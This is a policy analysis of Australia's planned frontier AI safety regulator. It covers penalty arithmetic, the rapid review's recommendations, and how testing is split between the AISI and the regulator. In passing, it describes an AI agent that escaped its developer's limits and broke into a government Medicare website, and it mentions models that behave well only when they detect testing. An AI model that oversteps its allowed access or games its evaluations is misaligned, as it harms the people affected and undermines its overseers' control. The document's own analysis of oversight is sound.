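| Share of delayed releases where further tests confirmed a danger | Nearly all, because the agency acts only in obvious cases | Almost none |
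| Share of appealed orders overturned | None for years, because the agency avoids hard cases | High |

Average times can hide long delays. If an agency decides 18 cases in three weeks each and two cases in 20 weeks each, the average is

(18 × 3 + 2 × 20) ÷ 20 = 4.7 weeks,

which describes none of them. The agency should publish the longest times as well, with reasons, and start counting when the developer files. Otherwise staff could improve the figures by declaring applications incomplete.

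The share of incidents that outsiders found first can also mislead. OpenAI found the Medicare breach itself, so the case would count in the system's favour even though the breach took a long time to find. The agency should therefore publish how long each discovery took. The rate at which developers comply with orders can mislead too, because an agency could reach 100% by ordering only what developers already planned to do.

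The hardest figure to interpret is the share of delays that proved necessary. Suppose that delaying a release costs A$20 million on average and that releasing a dangerous model would cost A$1 billion. A delay is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds

A$20 million ÷ A$1 billion = 2%.

Delaying releases would be well justified if further tests confirmed a danger in one delayed release out of ten, even though developers would complain that the agency was wrong 90% of the time. If the tests confirmed a danger in only one out of a hundred, the agency would be too cautious. With perhaps four delays a year, reviewers would need many years to tell which was the case from the numbers alone, so they would also have to read the files.

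Someone outside the agency should also calculate its results. The ANAO already audits the performance statements of some Australian agencies and could check these figures each year. The Act could also require a scheduled review to be brought forward if the figures were poor, for example if more than a quarter of decisions missed the deadline or outsiders found more than a third of incidents before the agency did. Ministers would then have no say in whether the review took place.

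## Australia: from advisory institute to planned regulator

Between 2021 and July 2026, Australian officials put forward four plans to make AI safer, but none produced a body that could punish a developer. The plan the government announced on 10 November 2026 would create one. Ministers have broadly settled what developers must do but have decided very little about the regulator.

### Four plans without a regulator

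In May 2021 the Australian Human Rights Commission, the country's public watchdog on rights and discrimination, recommended an AI Safety Commissioner in its report *Human Rights and Technology*. The government never created the post, which would have been an independent statutory office that a minister could not run like a team inside a department. The office would have helped existing regulators understand AI, watched for harmful uses, advised the government and published guidance, but left enforcement to the regulators. The report came out eighteen months before ChatGPT, and the commission worried mainly about unfair decisions, such as a program wrongly cutting off somebody's welfare payments.

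In September 2024 the industry department proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including testing, record-keeping and a way for people to challenge decisions. It asked the public whether Parliament should impose them by amending existing laws one by one, passing a framework law for existing regulators to apply, or passing an AI Act, which could have created a new regulator. A Senate inquiry soon backed dedicated legislation for high-risk uses across the economy, according to iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*.

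The government then changed its mind. Ed Husic, the minister behind the guardrails, lost his post in May 2025, and his colleagues became more interested in productivity. The Productivity Commission advised the government to try existing laws first, and it adopted that approach in the National AI Plan of December 2025. The Australian AISI, announced a week before the plan, could test models and advise regulators, but no developer had to cooperate with it. The Australian Government (2026) replied to the Senate inquiry on 1 April 2026, about sixteen months after the final report, and still wanted established laws to be the foundation for dealing with AI's risks.

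They had been warned about unauthorised actions by AI agents. In August 2025 a campaign group surveyed experts on how well government measures dealt with five threats from AI. Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) reports that 80% rated the measures against this threat as inadequate. A campaign group's survey is weak evidence of what experts in general believed, but ten months later an AI agent broke into a government website.

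The July 2026 announcement of national AI standards was mostly about data centres. The Prime Minister promised to make large data centres underwrite their own new power supply, pay to connect to the grid, cut their demand when electricity was short and use water efficiently. He also promised that artists would control whether companies trained AI on their work. The announcement mentioned safety only in passing. The new Office of AI, in the Prime Minister's department, would coordinate this work but had no power over developers.

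Two months later the government learned of the Medicare breach. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) reports that Albanese had already become more willing to intervene because of national security and the speed of the technology. The breach therefore did not start this change, but it probably explains the regulator, because the November plan included safety duties for developers and a body to enforce them, and the July plan had neither.

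### What the rapid review found

The Prime Minister's department (PM&C) reviewed the incident with cyber security officials, the Australian AISI and Services Australia. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* of 24 September required the reviewers to judge whether existing offences, penalties and enforcement were enough to deter such incidents. The arrangement was quick but not very independent. Services Australia had taken five days to confirm the flaw OpenAI reported, and was now helping to review its own conduct.

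The reviewers were still fairly critical of the government. Officials had been unsure whether the incident was a new kind of event, so they did not consider early on what it meant for policy or regulation. The people best placed to advise them, at the Australian AISI, did not hear of the breach until nine days after OpenAI's email, according to Information Age.

PM&C concluded that competition pushes developers to build more capable systems quickly, and that regulation should create "equally strong incentives for safety". The reviewers wanted "meaningful consequences for harmful conduct", but they also wanted Australia's approach to be founded on close cooperation with developers, as it already is in cyber security. These aims conflict when a company has harmful conduct to disclose, because disclosing it could expose the company to penalties.

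Four of their 18 recommendations matter most for the design of the regulator:

- Recommendation 2 is to encourage developers to do research, training and safety work in Australia, to give the government more leverage over them.
- Recommendation 3 is to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour and hacking by AI agents.
- Recommendation 4 is to explore ways of supporting prompt reports of incidents and near misses, such as legal protection for those who make them.
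- Recommendation 8 is to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation, a new "failure to prevent" offence, or both.

The government accepted all 18 recommendations, but accepting a recommendation to "consider" a measure doesn't commit it to adopting that measure. "Time-bound" also doesn't specify a deadline, and reports due within 72 hours would be very different from reports due within 15 days.

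Recommendation 4 refers to Australia's existing "Limited Use" protections, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Under these protections, a company that reports an attack on its systems to the national cyber agencies can be fairly confident that they will not give its report to a regulator to use against it. A regulator can still gather the same facts with its own powers, so the company does not have immunity.

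The protection was designed for victims of hacking and would be less suited to a developer whose model did the hacking. The developer would still face a fine once the regulator started asking questions, so the protection would remove only part of the developer's reason to keep quiet. If reports went straight to the new regulator, a strict version of the protection would stop it from using its best evidence, but if they went to the cyber agencies, the regulator might not hear of an incident for weeks.

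The "failure to prevent" offence would cover cases that hacking law misses because nobody intended the access. It would apply to a company responsible for developing a model that did something harmful, if the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

Australia already has an offence of this kind for foreign bribery. Since September 2024, a company has been guilty if somebody working for it bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Under the reviewers' proposed offence, prosecutors would instead normally have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the developer failed to take reasonable steps, using records that the developer holds in California. Putting the burden of proof on the developer,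 as the bribery law does, would make the offence much easier to prosecute.

### Six duties and an unnamed penalty

Ministers released the recommendations on 10 November but held back the report, which the department has since published. Albanese suggested the delay was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Also on 10 November, he announced the planned regulator and six duties for frontier AI companies. The table sets out what the law would still need to settle about each.

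| Duty | Open question |
|---|---|
| Keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment | Does this cover prototypes trained overseas? |
| Identify and manage serious risks | Which risks are serious, and how much risk may remain? |
| Notify the government of incidents rapidly | How soon, about what, and whom? |
| Allow independent evaluation of models | Before release or after, and with how much access? |
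| Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks | Can the regulator reject a weak one? |
| Respond to updated standards and rules | Who updates them, and can Parliament object? |

The duty to respond to updated rules may be the most important. It would let the government change the technical requirements without passing a new Act each time, which suits a fast-moving technology, but it could also give a minister a great deal of power. Australian law usually limits such power by letting either house of Parliament strike down new regulations within a set number of sitting days. The AI bill could apply that rule to updated standards.

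Albanese promised "significant penalties", but Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, notes that the government has yet to specify them. Australian privacy law is a likely model. Its maximum penalty for serious breaches is A$50 million or three times the benefit the company gained, whichever is higher. If a court can't determine the benefit, the second figure is instead 30% of the company's Australian turnover during the breach.

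That formula looks severe, but it might not deter a frontier developer. The imaginary developer with Australian sales of A$800 million a year stood to gain A$200 million by skipping its tests. A court would struggle to put a figure on the benefit of releasing a model a few weeks early, so for a breach lasting a year the maximum would probably be

0.30 × A$800 million = A$240 million.

The developer would lose money on average only if the chance of detection and proof exceeded

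A$200 million ÷ A$240 million ≈ 83%.

If the court could calculate the benefit, the maximum would be A$600 million and the chance would need to exceed only 33%. The wording of the fallback therefore matters at least as much as the headline figure. The bill could base the fallback on worldwide turnover instead.

Eight days after the announcement, the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British law, which make a useful checklist for Australia. On paper, Australia's six duties would fill three of these gaps by providing access to models, independent checks on developers' claims and mandatory incident reports. They would partly fill the gap on controls over training and internal use. Nothing in the announcement would fill the gap on the power to stop a model, and the duties don't cover extra safeguards before an irreversible release or protection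 for whistleblowers, although the protections in Recommendation 4 might be extended to employees.

The government had not introduced a bill by the start of December, when Information Age still described the legislation as due in 2027. Ministers have said early 2027 but have not given a date. Both houses set up a joint parliamentary committee on 20 August (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026, *From patchwork to playbook*). Its final report of 24 November made more than 40 recommendations and covered the new safety regulator, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

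### How people responded

Few of the people who responded publicly opposed having a regulator. They disagreed about what it would need in order to work.

The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, wants the government to set clear skill requirements for people who test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. "Where are those people in the plan?" its chief executive asked, according to Information Age. The society would benefit from a rule requiring qualified technology professionals, but the question is a good one because the announcement described duties in some detail and said little about who would check compliance.

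Some researchers wanted harsher punishment. Bot Mutiny quotes Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, who said that the people in charge of AI companies should be criminally liable because the companies are so rich that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". He is right about fines with a low cap, but an Australian prosecutor would find it hard to bring an executive in San Francisco to trial, because extradition from the United States normally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries. A fine that a developer must pay to keep selling in Australia might deter it more.

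Several Australian experts also wanted the authorities to prosecute OpenAI over the Medicare breach. The company will not face criminal penalties, and Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the breach would have broken the proposed laws. The laws probably should cover such a breach. Although the data was not sensitive, the model had escaped the limits its developer set, and OpenAI took almost a month to tell anyone after documenting the breach.

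Unions strongly supported the plan. In *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation*, the Australian Council of Trade Unions said that companies should accept such rules before they train frontier models in Australia. It also wants protection from job losses caused by AI, but that task would suit this regulator poorly and distract it from its main work.

OpenAI said it would work with the government on drafting the law and was still studying the proposals. It had already apologised, supported mandatory incident reporting and offered to help develop ways of disclosing such incidents. Its chief strategy officer told the parliamentary inquiry that new monitoring lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't, Xinhua reports. The company has good reason to be agreeable after such an embarrassment, so its position on details such as worldwide turnover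 or a power to stop models will be much more informative.

In Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps*, other technology firms mostly called the joint committee's report a solid start, provided the government acted on it. The firms quoted, such as Qlik and Xero, sell business software and do not build frontier models, so the regulator would cost them little.

Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, gave a more pointed response. She welcomed the standards but said the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain, particularly by attracting the computing used for training. She named copyright licensing as the main obstacle. Her argument resembles Recommendation 2, and both are partly right, since a developer with a large data centre near Sydney has more to lose by defying Australia.

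Australia already has some leverage over AI firms through sales and cloud services, enough to demand information. Hosting data centres would increase that leverage, but a government that has worked hard to attract one may not want to fine its main tenant. The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) describes ministers as trying to punish AI firms without discouraging their investment. The government has also promised artists control over AI training on their work, which may discourage firms from locating their computing in Australia.

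People who fear too much state power have reason to watch the bill closely. The James Madison Institute objects to American vetting because officials who can block a company's income can extract favours from it, and the same objection could apply in Australia. The Australian government buys from AI developers, promotes their data centres and has been harmed by one of their models, and it would also write their rules. So far it has proposed no licence and no power to stop a release, which is less coercion than the American government used in June 2026. The vaguest parts of the plan carry the most risk: an undefined "serious risk", rules that can change after the Act passes, and criminal penalties for "egregious" breaches. Clear definitions and published reasons would address much of the concern without weakening the regulator.

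### The parts of the planned regulator

The table compares what ministers had announced by early December with the choices that worked best, or failed least, for other regulators.

| Part | Decided | Undecided | What other regulators' experience favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To enforce safety and security duties | Whether the Act also names investment | Safety alone, or safety as the most important consideration |
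| Coverage | Developers of the most advanced models that want to operate in Australia | Any threshold, and what counts as operating | Duties on the whole company, starting at training |
| Powers | Significant penalties | Their size, and any power to inspect, order a fix or stop a model | A range of powers, with a quick stop order at the top |
| Information | Incident notices, published frameworks and independent evaluation | Deadlines, near misses, and access to records and staff | A short first notice, reports of harmless faults, and standing access |
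| Staff | The Australian AISI will evaluate models | How many technical staff the regulator itself gets | Enough specialists to disagree with developers |
| Money | No announced budget | Taxes, a levy or both | Several years of guaranteed money, with no single payer that matters too much |
| Independence | A dedicated regulator | Its minister, and how its head is appointed and dismissed | A statutory body outside the department that promotes the industry |
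| Accountability | Nothing specific | Appeals, publication and outside review | Published reasons, fast appeals and scheduled reviews |

The purpose clause needs particular care because the bill containing the safety duties will also set rules on data centres and copyright. An Act usually has only one purpose clause, so this one could cover both safety and investment. The government could give the safety provisions their own purpose clause or put them in a separate bill.

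A separate bill would also be safer politically. Labor has no majority in the Senate, so it needs votes from the Greens or the opposition. If they object to the copyright provisions in a combined bill, for instance, the dispute could delay the safety regulator for months.

The phrase "operate in Australia" would cover the Medicare prototype if it applied to whole companies, but it could miss a foreign developer that gives away its model and sells nothing in Australia. In the August 2025 survey, experts rated government measures against the misuse of open-weight models worst, with 86% calling them inadequate. None of the six duties deals specifically with such misuse. The regulator could still test these models and warn others about them, but it probably couldn't do much to their developers.

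Ministers have chosen the weaker of two options for getting information from AI companies. In October the joint committee asked the government to place independent experts inside the leading ones to report safety findings and incidents, which is close to continuous supervision. The government's November plan instead provides for independent evaluation of models. An evaluation shows what a model can do in a test, but an expert inside the company could also notice that staff rarely search their logs, which matters because slow discovery caused most of the delay in the Medicare case. Remote access to staff and records would give Australia some of the benefit of having experts on site.

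The regulator's independence will depend most on which minister is responsible for it. The industry minister is the worst candidate because he also has to attract AI investment. The Prime Minister's department already houses the Office of AI and could coordinate other agencies, but its closeness to politics would be a drawback in decisions about individual companies. The Attorney-General, whose portfolio includes the privacy regulator, has less to gain from AI investment such as new data centres.

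The government has already been accused of vetting the joint committee's October letter to the Prime Minister, and one senator was worried about political interference, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026). Nobody has shown that ministers changed the committee's advice. But an accusation like this would do more harm to a regulator, because developers and the public need to believe that its orders rest on evidence.

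The same letter proposed a continuing parliamentary inquiry to monitor AI and quickly review new rules, which would be useful for accountability. A standing committee would build knowledge that an occasional inquiry lacks, though its members would still need technical advice to judge a disputed test.

Setting up the regulator could also take years. Australia's naval nuclear regulator opened about two and a half years after the government announced it. At the same pace, the AI regulator would open around May 2029, when the most capable models of 2026 would be long out of date. The bill could bring the simplest duties into force first. Developers could start reporting incidents to the existing cyber agencies within weeks of the bill passing, because those agencies already take reports at all hours. The regulator could take over once it had staff.

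### Who tests and who enforces

Under the plan, the Australian AISI will carry out independent checks, and the regulator will punish companies that refuse them. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, confirmed this at the November press conference. The institute is independent of developers but not of the industry minister, since its staff work for his department.

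There are good reasons for the split. Skilled testers are scarce and the institute has already begun hiring them, so two public bodies bidding for the same people would waste money. The institute also depends on friendly relations with foreign testers such as the UK AISI. Developers would be less likely to let those testers share confidential results if the results could go straight to a body that could fine the developers.

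Separation has also worked well in aviation, where people speak more freely to NASA and to accident investigators because neither can punish them. But both bodies mainly help people learn from mistakes, whereas the Australian AISI would run evaluations that developers would be legally required to allow and that the regulator would presumably rely on. A developer that knows this will treat the institute's testers much as it would treat the regulator's own, so separation would bring few of the benefits that candour has brought to aviation.

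Nuclear safety offers a closer but less encouraging comparison. Japan's NISA relied on a separate technical organisation for much of its safety analysis. In 2014, after Fukushima, Japan merged that organisation into NISA's successor to give the new regulator more expertise of its own. France also kept its nuclear experts in an institute separate from the decision-making body for more than twenty years. It merged the two in January 2025, mainly to speed up decisions as it prepared to build more reactors.

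Many of the French institute's staff opposed its merger with the regulator, and critics feared that the public would no longer see when the regulator departed from its experts' advice. Keeping the two bodies separate does make such departures visible, but only if the experts publish their findings. The French institute also had well over a thousand staff. The Australian AISI is far smaller, which makes it easier to ignore or underfund.

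A hypothetical case shows how the split could fail. In March 2028 the institute finds that a new model's safeguards against helping hackers fail in three of 20 attempts. The regulator orders the developer to fix them. The developer replies with a 200-page critique of the test, and the regulator's lawyers ask the institute for a rebuttal within two weeks. But the industry minister has just announced that the developer will expand its data centre, and the department has moved two of the institute's testers to a project on AI skills. The rebuttal is late and thin, so the regulator settles for the developer's promise to review the safeguards.

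A minister who cannot interfere with the regulator directly could still weaken it by managing the body that supplies its evidence. This could happen without anyone breaking the law or giving an improper order, and the regulator would still be independent on paper. As with earlier regulators, the regulator would have too little expertise of its own, and the department advising it would have conflicting purposes.

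The institute's budget points the same way. In the 80-person agency, 16 people test models and 15 do research. At ARPANSA's rates for pay and supplies, plus a supplement of A$100,000 for specialists, each would cost A$320,000 a year. Together they would cost

31 × A$320,000 = A$9.9 million a year.

The institute's permanent funding is A$7.9 million, which also has to pay for managers, advice to ministers and computing. Parliament could therefore create a well-funded regulator whose evidence comes from an underfunded institute. If the duty to allow evaluations starts in 2027 or 2028, the institute will need more money just as its budget is due to shrink.

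The simplest solution is to move the institute's testers into the regulator, so that the head who decides on an order also controls the people who can defend it. The rest of the institute could keep the research partnerships and confidential exchanges with foreign testers that depend on goodwill. It could also collect voluntary reports of small failures, since a body without powers is better placed to do so. The move would cause the government some embarrassment, because it announced the institute only in November 2025, but it would not waste the staff already hired.

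If ministers keep the split, the statute should make the institute answer to the regulator for this part of its work. The regulator should be able to order a particular test, set the deadline and see every result, including the failed runs. Funding for these tests should go through the regulator's budget so that the industry department can't spend it on something else. The institute should also publish its conclusion on each model, with dangerous details removed, before the regulator decides what to do.

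Even then, the regulator would need perhaps five or six testers of its own. They could not examine every release, but they could repeat the most disputed tests, notice when the institute had asked the wrong question and explain the results to a judge. Working more closely with the cyber agencies, as the review recommends, would help the institute with hacking tests, where those agencies have long experience. It would help less with biological risks, or with a model that behaves well only because it has detected that it is being tested.
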